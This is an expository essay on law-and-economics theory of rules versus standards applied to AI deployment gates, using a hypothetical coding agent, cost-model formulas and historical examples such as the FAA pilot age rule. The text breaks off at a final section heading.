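# Rules versus standards for AI deployment gates: what law and economics predicts

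## What deployment gates, rules and standards are

A deployment gate is a decision point at which an AI system gets more users, tasks, places or autonomy only if it meets a criterion. For example, a bank that has tried a customer-service agent on a few hundred conversations may require a review board's approval before the agent answers every customer, and a state may let driverless cars onto some streets but make the operator apply again for the freeways. Whoever writes the criterion can fix its content in advance, which lawyers call a rule, or name a goal and leave someone to judge each case as it arises, which they call a standard. Lawmakers have long faced the same choice, and law and economics, the field that studies legal institutions through their costs and their effects on behaviour, has a theory of when each form works better. The theory was developed for cases such as speeding drivers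 and ageing pilots, but it also yields predictions about AI gates.

In AI policy, "standard" usually means a published technical specification, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. Such a document may consist almost wholly of what lawyers call rules, so the engineer's use of the word is nearly the opposite of the lawyer's.

### How use widens

An expansion request is an application to pass a gate, and the reviewer is whoever decides it (an internal board, an outside assessor, a regulator or a court). Applicants can ask for many kinds of expansion. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a procedure for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. It lists the ways an operator can limit or widen the release of a change: by share of requests, users or client organisations, tools, kinds of data,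 time and budget.

An AI agent can gain autonomy while its number of users stays the same. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for companies that run AI agents, has five readiness levels. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no sensitive data. At level 1 it may look up and summarise approved information, and at level 2 it may prepare an action that a person must approve. A level 3 agent carries out limited actions within set bounds without asking, and a level 4 agent runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The step from level 2 to level 3 may add no users, but it is probably the largest of the four because a person no longer reviews each action before it happens.

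"Places" covers working conditions as well as streets. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends releasing agents only under conditions for which they have been validated. It describes a sequence of gates: offline tests that show no loss against earlier versions, then a sandbox with hostile and unfamiliar inputs, then a small live trial with quick rollback. Gates can also come well before any customer sees the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) follows a model from research to use inside the company before any use outside it. Permission can also be reduced after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deployment as a governed stage with criteria for release, update and retraction, and calls for criteria that match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of what it can do.

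### Before or after the act

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two only by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Kaplow illustrates the difference with two laws against speeding. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature has decided how fast is too fast before a driver reaches the expressway, so a court only has to determine how fast the car was going. A law against driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard. The court must determine the car's speed and also decide whether it was excessive for that road, traffic and weather. Under both laws, someone weighs the time a driver saves against the accidents that speed causes, and the weighing differs only in whether it happens before or after the driver acts.

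*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) gives an older definition, based on what the criterion refers to. A standard refers directly to one of the law's purposes, as "good faith" and "due care" do, so a judge has to find the facts and then assess them in the light of that purpose. A rule tells an official to respond in a set way whenever certain easily recognised facts are present, such as a person having reached the age of legal majority. Kennedy called this quality of rules "formal realizability", a term borrowed from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering, and treated it as a matter of degree. Kennedy's and Kaplow's definitions nearly always classify criteria the same way, because a criterion that names only a purpose leaves its content to be decided later. Kaplow's has the practical advantage of letting one compare the costs of deciding that content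 early or late.

### Who may fly an airliner

A rule can be longer and subtler than a standard. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates this with an imagined official who must say when an airline pilot should stop flying. The official's rough aim is to retire a pilot when the expected cost of the accidents that pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver tried three wordings.

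- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after a sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly one who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- Nobody may fly one who falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

The age limit and the tables are both rules because the official decides everything before any pilot reports for work, although the age limit depends on one fact and the tables on many. "Unreasonable risk" is a standard. The examiner chooses how much detail goes into applying it, and might run every test in the tables or just look at a birth certificate. Kaplow later explicitly distinguished how complex a law is from whether its content is set early or late.

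Diver judged the wordings by three qualities. A wording is transparent if the people who must use it agree on what its words mean, accessible if they can apply it without great effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes the policymaker wanted. The birthday rule is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, though applying them takes a lot of work. "Unreasonable risk" comes close to stating the policymaker's aim, but examiners will interpret it in widely different ways.

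These grades come from the wording alone, and Diver warned against trusting them. If everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the standard would be as transparent as an explicit age limit. Precedent, meaning past decisions that later reviewers follow, can bring a standard close to a rule in this way. Diver also sketched a test in which a sample of users decide hypothetical cases. Transparency is scored by how often they agree with one another, congruence by how often they agree with the rulemaker, and accessibility by how long they take. Diver thought these measures expensive and imperfect. They would probably cost less for a gate, where a small number of reviewers work from written files.

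A gate's breadth is also separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Kennedy pointed out that an age of majority for all purposes and an age for making contracts are both rules, though the first applies to far more situations, and that standards of care also vary in breadth. A company could likewise write one gate for all its AI systems or a gate for each, using rules or standards in either case.

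### Criteria in between

Few criteria in use are pure rules or pure standards. One common mixture is the presumptive rule, which fixes an answer in advance but lets the applicant or the reviewer overturn it by showing that the case is unusual. Diver doubted that adding exceptions to a rule helps much. If an age limit of 60 for pilots exempts those who are fit, someone has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a test of weightlifting and running measures the wrong thing, and a full medical table brings back the work that a simple age limit avoids.

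The age-60 rule, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 1959, shows how much a presumption depends on the people who administer it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted that the rule carries an obvious risk of being over-inclusive, meaning that it stops pilots who would have been safe. According to ACUS, the FAA apparently accepted that risk because accidents would do more harm, and the FAA also pointed out that no test then existed that could measure each pilot's ability well enough. Pilots could petition for an exemption, but in December 1995, after reviewing the studies and comments, the FAA kept the rule and granted none of the petitions before it, so for those pilots the presumption worked as a strict rule.

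Designers of AI gates have arrived at a different mixture, a numerical test with judgment in the middle. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests may go into production, an agent below 80% may not, and a human operator with the right authority decides on everything between. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a deployment gate as a function with three possible outputs:

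$$G = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if the test suite passes and } C \ge C_{\min} \\ \text{block} & \text{if the test suite fails} \\ \text{manual review} & \text{if the result is inconclusive or } C < C_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is coverage, a measure between 0 and 1 of how much the tests exercised, and $C_{\min}$ is the least coverage the gate accepts. Test results can be inconclusive because agents behave differently from run to run. The paper proposes sending inconclusive results to a person because teams may prefer human oversight to blocking everything. In both schemes, a rule handles the clear cases. For the cases in between, the gate is a standard unless someone has also written down what the person must look for.

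A fixed threshold can also trigger a standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines capability thresholds, stated levels of model ability that meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. An internal advisory group and the company's leadership decide what is sufficient. Their evidence might be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), with full safety cases as the aspiration. A rule can settle whether a developer has produced the documentation, but someone still has to judge whether its argument is good enough.

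A requirement can also be a standard at one layer of law and a rule at another. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) ask how specific the requirements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A statute might require systems to be "safe and secure" and leave a regulator or company to define that phrase numerically. The statute is then a standard, but the applicant faces a rule at the gate. Predictions of how applicants behave should be based on the gate.

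### From the court to the gate

The legal theory has a lawmaker, a citizen who acts and a court that judges the act. At a deployment gate, whoever writes the criterion acts as the lawmaker, the applicant as the citizen and the reviewer as the court. The act is building and testing the system. Diver's example of pilots makes the theory easier to apply to deployment gates, because a pilot's licence is already a gate where the regulator applies its criterion before any accident.

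The analogy between deployment gates and liability law is imperfect because they apply standards at different times. A court applies a standard after the harm, while a reviewer at a gate applies it after the maker has built and tested the system but before the public is exposed to wider use. The maker therefore learns what the standard requires only after spending money on a guess. A wrong guess leads to delay and rebuilding, rather than the damages a careless driver would face. The reviewer has no injury to examine and must use small trials to forecast what will happen on a larger scale.

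Gate reviewers also decide a larger share of cases than courts do. Most drivers never go to court, so judges spend time interpreting a vague speeding law only in the few cases that reach them, whereas reviewers have to spend time judging every expansion request. Reviewers are also not always as independent as courts. At an internal gate like OpenAI's, they are part of the company that wants to deploy.

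In Lonkar's procedure, a modified agent passes the statistical part of the gate if it gains at least a margin δ on one chosen objective and loses no more than a margin ε on any protected ability. Operators must fix both margins before anyone sees the audit results, which stops a reviewer from changing them to suit the outcome. But the criterion is a rule in Kaplow's sense only if the builder knew the margins before building. Margins set after the build can't guide the builder, even if they are set before the audit.

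### A coding agent with five clients

Suppose a company makes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software in clients' own files. The agent serves 5 client companies, and its maker wants it to serve 500. It must first pass a deployment gate, for which the gate's author has drafted two criteria. One is a rule that allows at most 2 harmful actions in 10,000 supervised tasks. The other is a standard that requires the risk to be acceptably low, judged on all the evidence.

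Under the rule, the maker can see the limit before starting work, and the reviewer only has to count harmful actions. This requires the rule's author to have also defined what a harmful action is, which tasks qualify and who supervises them. If the reviewer decides afterwards whether deleting a test file was harmful, the rule has become partly a standard. Under the standard, the reviewer can consider how bad the harmful actions were as well as how many there were, and whether the first 5 clients resemble the next 495. The reviewer can also consider that a hundred times as many clients, with the same workload and error rate, would mean about a hundred times as many harmful actions. A presumptive version would approve the agent if it took 2 or fewer harmful actions, unless the reviewer found a particular cause for alarm.

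The choice between the drafts depends on specification cost, predictability, misfit and gaming. Specification cost is the extra work of finding out in advance why the limit should be 2 rather than 1 or 5, which Kaplow's inequalities compare with later savings. Predictability favours the rule, because a maker who must guess what "acceptably low" will mean may build in too much safety or too little. Misfit is the gap between a criterion and its aim, and rules may or may not be more prone to it than standards. The rule is over-inclusive if it stops an acceptably safe agent for 3 trivial slips, and under-inclusive if it passes a dangerous one whose single slip erased a client's database. A maker games the rule by picking easy tasks until the count falls to 2, while the risk to the 500 clients stays the same.

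## The cost model: when writing a criterion in advance pays

Choosing a limit in advance takes work upfront but saves some work with each later applicant and review. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, built an early economic theory of law's precision on this trade-off. They argued that lawmakers should make a law more precise as long as the added precision saves more than it costs. The costs include drafting the rule, forbidding some harmless acts, missing some harmful ones, and revising the rule when conditions change. The savings arise because people spend less to find out what the law allows, and because disputes cost less when judges have less to decide and litigants who can foresee the result tend to settle. Since drafting is paid for once and most of the savings recur, precision is most worthwhile where the same conduct comes up often.

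### Promulgation, choice, enforcement

Kaplow (1992) turned this reasoning into a model with three stages. In the first, promulgation, a legislature enacts either a rule or a standard. A rule costs more to enact by an amount k, the specification cost, because officials have to do their research before the law takes effect. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the model, gives the example of water pollution. Officials must study which substances are hazardous, and at what level, before they can list the ones that nobody may release. If they instead forbid the release of "hazardous substances", they can leave those studies for later.

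At the choice stage, n people decide how to act, and each may first pay for legal advice. Advice about a standard costs more than advice about a rule by c, the prediction cost, because a lawyer can look up a rule in the statute book but has to study past cases to forecast how a court will apply a standard. At the enforcement stage, each act has a chance p of leading to a proceeding, which costs more under a standard than under a rule by e, the application cost.

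People buy legal advice only when it is worth its price. The value of information, *I*, is how much advice lowers the total a person expects to pay for precautions and legal penalties, excluding the lawyer's fee. It is zero for someone who would act the same way whatever the lawyer said. Learning what a rule requires costs *r*, and learning what a standard requires costs *r* + *c*. Kaplow's three cases depend on whether *I* is below *r*, between *r* and *r* + *c*, or above *r* + *c*.

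### Who finds out what the law requires

When I is less than r, nobody looks up the law in either form. People act on a guess, and they have no reason to guess differently about a rule they have not read than about a standard no court has yet applied. Their conduct is therefore the same under both, and a rule saves money only in court. It costs more than a standard if

$$k > npe.$$

Eric Posner (1997) argues in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that a legislature should not spend money researching what might cause accidents if they are likely to be few and courts can assess them efficiently.

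When I is greater than r + c, everybody pays for advice under either form. Conduct is again the same, because everyone knows what the law requires and the model gives both forms the same content. But each of the n people now pays c more under a standard, so a rule costs more only if

$$k > nc + npe.$$

The term nc does not depend on p, so a rule can be worth writing even if courts almost never hear a case, provided that many people consult their lawyers. Kaplow warns against judging the need for a rule by the number of reported decisions, which may be low because harm is rare or because most disputes settle. Negligence suits, by contrast, are common, but some arise from events so unusual that lawmakers would have gained nothing by writing a rule for them in advance.

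Between these two cases, when I is more than r but less than r + c, people will pay to learn a rule but not a standard. This is the only case in which the form of the law changes what people do. Under a rule, each person gains I by choosing with better information and pays r for it, so a rule costs more only if

$$k > n(I - r) + npe.$$

The condition as written holds p constant across rules and standards. In the full model, as Eric Posner describes it, better precautions also change the number of accidents, and therefore the number of proceedings.

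Real populations include all three kinds of people. If a law lists the roads that trucks may use for hazardous cargo, most drivers will ignore it because they never carry any, but the haulage firms that carry such cargo every week will study it closely. Kaplow concludes that widespread ignorance of a detailed law need not mean the detail is wasted. To apply the model to a mixed population, one adds up each person's saving, which is nothing for those who would learn neither a rule nor a standard, I − r for those who would read a rule but not a standard, and c for those who would learn either.

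The model's main prediction is that writing a rule in advance is more worthwhile when the situations it covers arise often. Many small dry cleaners dispose of much the same fluids, so it would be wasteful for each to work out what those fluids do to groundwater and for courts to hear the evidence again in every case. If hardly anyone uses a substance, most of the situations a rule might cover will never arise, so officials needn't write one.

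### A version for gates

The 1997 entry notes that the model applies differently to licences. An official decides on a licence before the licensed activity begins, so it may matter less whether the law's content was ready in advance. Two of the model's effects remain. An authority can still save work by answering a question once for a whole class of applicants, and applicants' expectations about the decision will still influence the choices they make before they apply, which is when an AI system's maker does most of the building.

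The following adaptation to deployment gates is not Kaplow's. Let n be the number of expansion requests that raise the same question during the criterion's useful life. The reviewer decides every one of them, so p = 1. If every applicant also tries to work out the criterion before building, a rule costs more than a standard only if

$$k > n(c + e), \qquad \text{with break-even at} \qquad n^{*} = \frac{k}{c + e}.$$

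Suppose the trials and analysis behind a numerical limit cost k = $600,000. Under a standard, each applicant spends an extra c = $20,000 on predicting the decision, and each review takes an extra e = $40,000 of the reviewer's time. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The standard then costs $60,000 more per request, so the rule and the standard cost the same at 10 requests. With 4 requests the standard is $360,000 cheaper, and with 25 the rule is $900,000 cheaper.

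The number of requests matters here, regardless of how many users each one concerns. If the coding agent's maker goes from 5 clients to 500 in one step, it makes one request. If it pauses for approval at 20 and at 100, it makes three. On cost alone, a company with a single such agent should leave the decision to judgment, and a regulator expecting 30 companies with similar agents should set the limit in writing beforehand. Only similar requests count. If a company receives 40 requests in a year for coding agents, medical chatbots and warehouse robots, the limit for coding agents may apply to only 6 of them.

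Timing also raises the break-even point, because the author pays k at the start and recovers it slowly. At 2 requests a year, a rule saves $120,000 annually and recovers k in five years without discounting, or in the eighth year if the author discounts future savings at 10% a year. The formula also assumes that the criterion lasts that long, but many criteria will not, because the systems they govern keep changing.

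The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the regulator pays k and e while the applicants pay c. A regulator that considers only its own budget will compare k with ne and find that a rule breaks even at 15 requests instead of 10. If it expects 12, it will choose a standard even though a rule would cost less overall. Kaplow mentions this bias and credits the point to Diver, who named such a gap between private and social preferences as one of two likely causes of badly drafted regulations, along with poor information.

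### Building to a known requirement

A maker usually settles the design of a system long before asking to expand it, and design changes cost more after that. Suppose the coding agent's maker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the reviewer will require human approval before the agent deletes any file. Building in an approval step from the start would cost $20,000, and adding one after a refusal would cost $50,000. Without more information, the maker will wait, because the expected cost of waiting is $10,000. If it knew what the reviewer would require, it would build the step only when needed, at an expected cost of $4,000. The information is therefore worth $6,000. The maker will spend $1,000 to read a rule, but it won't spend $21,000 to predict how a reviewer will apply a standard. So under a standard, there is a one-in-five chance that the reviewer will refuse the agent and the maker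 will have to add the step for $50,000.

This is the guidance effect, which corresponds to Kaplow's case where people learn a rule but not a standard. A known requirement leads applicants to build safeguards early, when they cost less. Anthropic has described its own capability thresholds as an incentive of this kind. In the example, each applicant gains $5,000 from the rule after the cost of reading it, and the reviewer still saves $40,000, so the rule breaks even between 13 and 14 requests.

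The table shows about how many acts or requests it takes for a rule to break even in this case, in the other two cases, and under a liability law where only 1 act in 100 ends up in court. The values of k, c and e are the same throughout.

| What people learn before they act | 1 act in 100 leads to a proceeding | Every request gets a review |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a rule nor a standard | 1,500 | 15 |
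| A rule but not a standard | 111 | 13 |
| Either one | 29 | 10 |

Under the liability law, the answer depends heavily on how well people inform themselves, and a legislature that misjudged this could be wrong by a factor of 50. How well people inform themselves matters much less at the deployment gate, because the reviewer's $40,000 makes up most of the saving in every row.

A rule can guide developers better than a standard even when reviewers applying the standard would draw finer distinctions. Kaplow points out that a refinement affects conduct only if people can predict it. For example, a reviewer might waive the approval step for agents that can delete only temporary files, but a developer who can't foresee the waiver will still spend money building the step.

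Uncertainty can also distort how much safety people build in. Under the negligence rule, taking slightly more care may free a person from all liability, so people who don't know exactly how much care is required tend to take much more than that. Kaplow cites the suggestion that fear of malpractice suits makes doctors practise overly defensive medicine, though very great uncertainty can instead lead to too little care. A gate has a similar cutoff, since an agent that just passes gets its 500 clients and one that just fails gets none. Applicants who must guess at a standard will therefore probably build in too much safety if they have a fair idea of what the reviewer wants, and some may give up on meeting it if they have no idea.

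### What the first decision saves

The break-even figure of 10 holds only if every request decided under a standard costs the same. In practice, reviewers follow precedent, which Kaplow treats as converting a standard, perhaps only partly, into a rule.

To put this into the gate formula, let d be the share of the extra cost that a first decision removes from each later request, and let w be the additional cost of a first review thorough enough to guide the rest. A rule then costs more than a standard if

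$$k > (c + e) + w + (n - 1)(1 - d)(c + e).$$

If the first decision removes 90% of the later cost and takes no additional work, the first request costs an extra $60,000 and each later request costs an extra $6,000. The rule then breaks even at 91 requests, compared with 10 without precedent.

But a decision that will guide later reviewers probably deserves more work. Kaplow notes that spending a lot to get one case exactly right is rarely worthwhile unless the decision sets a precedent. If the reviewer of the first coding agent spends another $100,000 on trials and written reasons, the break-even point falls to about 74 requests. If the first review needs the same $600,000 study as a rule, the standard costs more from the first request.

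Kaplow therefore asks why a legal system should ever wait for a precedent when it could announce a rule at once. The system will eventually have to do most of the work of writing the rule anyway, and until then people go without guidance, sometimes for decades after lawyers have identified the question. The main reason to wait is to learn more, but Kaplow doubts that courts learn much, because a case supplies a single data point and a study would usually supply better evidence sooner. Waiting is easier to defend at a deployment gate. The first few expansions show how an agent behaves in real clients' files, which no study could have shown beforehand, and the reviewer can ask for the records.

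Precedent lowers costs only for people who can read it. Teams inside one company can look up their own board's past decisions, but a rival company can't, so it still incurs the full cost c. A regulator that wants the savings has to publish its reasons, with enough detail about each system for the next applicant to tell whether its own is similar. How long the savings last depends on how long new systems resemble the one in the first decision.

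Authorities can also give guidance without either a formal rule or a decided case. If everyone knows that a court is likely to rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, Kaplow considers this almost the same as having a rule that adopts the study's results. At a gate, a reviewer could publish the tests it finds persuasive. Kaplow also mentions anticipatory adjudication, in which a party asks for a legal decision before starting an activity. The coding agent's maker could seek an early decision by showing the reviewer its design, which would reduce c for that one request but take some of the reviewer's time.

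### Where the numbers would come from

Eric Posner doubts that lawmakers can use the model, because they lack the numbers it requires. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the size of the harm, and the chance of an accident both when people know the law and when they do not. A legislature that held hearings broad enough to supply these estimates would also learn what the law should require, and might as well enact the rule. If it held narrower hearings, only to choose the form of the law, it would first have to decide whether those hearings were worth their cost, which might require another study, and so on with no obvious end. Posner grants that the same difficulty arises throughout economics and does not refute the field, but thinks it is more serious here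 because the whole purpose of the model is to economise on the cost of making law.

The objection is weaker for a gate, because one can often estimate what a study would cost without knowing what it would find. Before running any trials, a company can tell that choosing between a limit of 2 harmful actions and a limit of 5 would take six months of them. After a few requests, it will also know how long reviews take. Errors are easiest to make near the break-even point, but they cost little there. An author who writes the rule and then receives only 9 requests has wasted $60,000, a tenth of k. If the author expects 200 requests, the repeated costs are 20 times k, and the standard could be cheaper only if the author's estimates were badly wrong. A rough guess is therefore usually enough.

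Posner also objects that lawmakers do not behave as the model describes. Legislatures mostly copy from the common law, their own earlier statutes or other countries. Courts look at earlier decisions. If those decisions agree about a recurrent set of facts, a court may derive a rule from them, and if they are few or inconsistent, it may assert a standard. This practice fits the model's main prediction quite well because it produces rules where cases recur, even though judges do not add up costs. Copying fits too, because it reduces k to the cost of adapting an existing text. A gate's author who copies a limit risks using one that came from trials of a different system.

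### Where the assumptions give way

Kaplow's comparison isolates timing by giving the rule and the standard the same content. Few gate authors can choose between two such criteria. A reviewer with an extra $40,000 to spend can't reproduce a $600,000 study, so the rule may reflect better evidence. On the other hand, the reviewer can examine the particular agent and notice things that the rule's author never imagined. Suppose that, on balance, individual judgment avoids mistakes worth m per request. The condition for a rule to cost more becomes

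$$k > n(c + e - m).$$

If m is $30,000, the break-even point doubles to 20 requests. If m reaches $60,000, a rule doesn't pay however many requests arrive. A gate's author therefore needs a rough idea, from outside the cost model, of how badly a fixed limit would misjudge individual cases.

The comparison also assumes that the reviewer tries to apply the standard as its author intended. If the reviewer leans towards approval, the standard will in effect be laxer than the rule, and it will save money on specification but allow unsafe expansions. A reviewer who fears blame may instead hold back acceptable systems. Either bias makes m smaller or even negative, which lowers the number of requests at which a rule becomes worthwhile.

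The third case also assumes that I, the gain to the person who buys advice, is an equal gain to society. In Kaplow's account, this holds in the simplest setting, where people pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors. In other settings, people may buy too much advice or too little, for example because they misjudge its worth or because it helps them get around the law. Kaplow even allows that some uncertainty may be desirable in tax law, where precise knowledge makes evasion easier.

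At a gate, the private value of advice can be higher or lower than its social value. The approval step would protect the agent's 5 existing clients as soon as it was built, but the maker counts that benefit only if it would otherwise have had to pay for their lost files, so it may buy too little advice about what makes the agent safe. The maker counts the revenue from 495 new clients in full, so it may spend heavily on learning how to satisfy the reviewer, whether or not what it learns makes the agent safer.

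All three assumptions fail when a company writes, meets and judges its own criterion. The company does have one advantage over a regulator, because it bears k, c and e itself and so has a strong incentive to choose the form with the lowest total cost. But people outside the company may suffer much of the harm from a bad decision, and the company can leave that harm out of its calculations. Those who must meet the criterion can also push for a more lenient one. For example, engineers who know that their agent takes about 3 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks can argue for a limit of 4 in 10,000. A low prediction cost could mean that the reviewers explain themselves well, or that the builders can usually persuade them.

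A company can also change its rule when compliance becomes expensive. Suppose the limit is 2 harmful actions, the trial ends with 3, and wider release would bring in $5 million. The company can raise the limit to 3 in one meeting. If the engineers expect this, they have no reason to build to a limit of 2, and the $600,000 spent on choosing it has bought no guidance. The reviewers will also have to debate the amendment, which brings back the cost e that the rule was supposed to save. Reviewers can set aside a precedent just as easily. Kaplow's inequality holds only if the reviewer applies the same criterion that people read beforehand. Inside a single company, that probably depends on someone who can refuse the change, such as an outside assessor with a veto or a client whose contract fixes the limit at 2.

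## The theory when the regulated system keeps changing

A rule may go out of date before it has been applied to the 10 requests needed to save as much work as it took to write. Lawyers usually conclude that standards suit a changing field better than rules, because reviewers can apply them afresh to each case. A duty to drive with reasonable care made sense in 1920 and still does, but a speed limit chosen for the cars of 1920 would be absurdly low on an expressway. Similarly, a reviewer can ask whether a coding agent's risk is acceptably low both when the agent suggests single lines of code and when it rewrites whole programs unattended.

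Kaplow qualifies this claim by noting that how easily a law can change is itself a design choice. A limit in a statute may stay in force for years after it has stopped making sense, while a company board can replace the same limit at its next meeting. Standards can also become outdated. If reviewers judge this year's agent by a precedent about one from two years ago, they are applying an old limit, though an unwritten one. A fair comparison should use a rule and a standard that are equally easy to revise.

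### How a criterion goes stale

Salvador (2026) found in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* that legal scholars often call laws obsolete but seldom define the word. After reviewing 62 works published between 1930 and 2024, Salvador proposed defining an obsolete rule as one that has become less likely to have mainly desirable effects because circumstances have changed and its assumptions no longer hold. Salvador describes four ways this can happen, and any of them could affect a rule for the coding agent.

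- People stop obeying or enforcing the rule. If an agent finishes 10,000 tasks in a morning, nobody can supervise them all, and reviewers may quietly stop insisting on it.
- The rule no longer serves its purpose. A test of safe coding stops separating safer agents from more dangerous ones once every agent passes it.
- The purpose itself disappears. Human approval for each deletion has little point once clients' systems keep a copy of every deleted file.
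- The rule starts to do harm. The same approval step could hold up an agent that is repairing a security flaw during an attack.

A single rule can fail in several of these ways at once. Salvador adds that identifying an obsolete rule requires judging which effects are desirable as well as finding evidence of what the rule does. Two reviewers could agree that every agent now passes a test but disagree about whether the test is obsolete, because one thinks the agents have become safer and the other thinks the test has become too easy.

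### How much detail to write

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, turned the usual argument about change into a model. They treat rules and standards as the two ends of a scale and let the lawmaker choose a point on it, the degree of specificity *s*. Leaving out some of their variables, the lawmaker maximises

$$N\,V(s,\omega) - F(s,\lambda) - N\,C(s).$$

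Here *N* is how often courts apply the law, *V* is its average value each time, *F* is the fixed cost of enacting it, and *C* is the cost of deciding one case. The rate of obsolescence is *ω*, and *λ* is the difficulty of fitting a new provision into the existing law. Since detail costs more at first and saves money later, as Ehrlich and Posner argued, the lawmaker should keep adding it until

$$N\,(V_s - C_s) = F_s,$$

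where each subscript means the change that a little more detail produces. At that point, the last bit of detail costs as much to enact as it returns over all *N* cases.

The model predicts more detailed laws when cases are frequent, and less detailed ones when laws go out of date quickly or are hard to amend. If cases become more frequent while laws go out of date faster, the best level of detail could rise or fall. Fon and Parisi expect this in a booming area of law. It is probably also usual at AI gates, where requests multiply because the technology is advancing.

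Fon and Parisi's prediction about obsolescence follows closely from their assumption that extra detail is worth less when the world changes faster. That may be true on average, but a specific criterion can still last. "At most 2 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks" is about as specific as "at least 90% on this set of coding tests", and it will probably outlast the tests by years. Their full model also predicts more detail where courts are specialised, because they assume that each added detail saves specialists more time. One could as easily assume that a specialist review board needs the detail less.

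Fon and Parisi support the model by counting the articles in civil codes. The French code of 1804 has 387 articles on contracts and sales but only 5 on torts, the law of wrongful injury. Fon and Parisi attribute the gap to the industrial revolution, which was changing how people got hurt and had made older, more detailed tort rules obsolete. The German code of 1900 has 30 articles on torts, and a draft European code of 2004 has 62. By then, in their account, accidents were changing more slowly. Articles on property rise from 194 in the French code to 442 in the German one, as property law became more stable after the end of feudalism.

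These counts fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. A long chapter may cover more subjects rather than treat them in more detail, and Fon and Parisi explained the differences after seeing them. The law of agency, which concerns people who act on behalf of others, fits less well. Fon and Parisi say its rules grew in number once commerce became more stable. The European draft does have 48 articles on agency, but the Israeli draft of 2004 has 14, fewer than the 26 in the French code two centuries earlier.

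### A criterion's useful life

The break-even formula for gates extends to criteria that expire. (This extension and its figures are illustrative and do not come from the legal literature.) If *a* requests arrive each year and a criterion stays useful for *L* years, it governs *aL* requests, so a rule pays only if

$$aL > \frac{k}{c+e}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > \frac{k}{a(c+e)}.$$

With the earlier figures, the rule costs $600,000 to write and saves $60,000 per request. At 12 requests a year, it must stay useful for more than 10 months to save money overall.

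Suppose the gate's author can spend the $600,000 on either of two criteria. The first is a pass mark on a set of coding tests that every new agent will be able to pass in 4 months' time. It would apply to 4 requests and save $240,000, for a loss of $360,000. The second is a limit on harmful actions in supervised work. It might stay meaningful for 3 years, because an erased database costs a client the same whichever model erased it. It would apply to 36 requests and save $2.16 million, for a gain of $1.56 million. AI progresses at the same speed in both cases, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how long the particular criterion stays useful.

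Faster progress may not change whether a rule or a standard is better. If makers release new agents twice as often, a test might last half as long but govern twice as many requests a year. It would then govern the same total number of requests, which is the ambiguous case in Fon and Parisi's model.

Limits on harm rates can also become outdated. If a typical task grows from a ten-minute repair to a week's work, a limit of 2 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks becomes far stricter per hour of work. An author who expects this could count harmful actions per hour, or per client per month. The limit would then last longer, although someone would have to check that an hour of an agent's work still means roughly the same thing.

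Kaplow's point about ease of change applies here to the cost of replacing a criterion. Each version of the coding test lasts four months and saves $240,000, so a replacement is worthwhile if it costs less than that. At $200,000 per replacement, each new version would gain $40,000, and the author would need nine replacements, or three years, to make up the $360,000 lost on the first version. At $50,000 per replacement, two would be enough. An author who plans from the start to replace the test cheaply, for example by building a large pool of tasks and releasing a few at a time, can therefore afford a criterion that would otherwise be too short-lived.

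### Whether a ruling on one model covers the next

Precedent also saves less when models keep changing. In the earlier example, it cut the extra cost of each later request from $60,000 to $6,000, on the assumption that every later agent resembled the first. If makers replace their models every four months and reviewers start afresh each time, the saving applies to only 3 more requests after each first decision.

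Over three years with 36 requests, a standard costs an extra $270,000 if its precedents carry over completely and $702,000 if they lapse every four months. A rule that lasted the whole three years would cost $600,000, so the standard is $330,000 cheaper than the rule in the first case and $102,000 more expensive in the second.

Part of a ruling will probably carry over to the next model. If the reviewer of the first coding agent decided that deleting a test file counts as a harmful action, that decision also applies to an agent built on a newer model. But the next reviewer can learn very little from a finding that the first agent rarely deleted test files, because the new model may behave differently. A reviewer can make precedents last longer by recording decisions about what counts as harm separately from findings about what one agent did. Makers can then rely on those decisions when they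 design their next agent, and the reviewer needs new trials only to update the findings.

### Writing now or later

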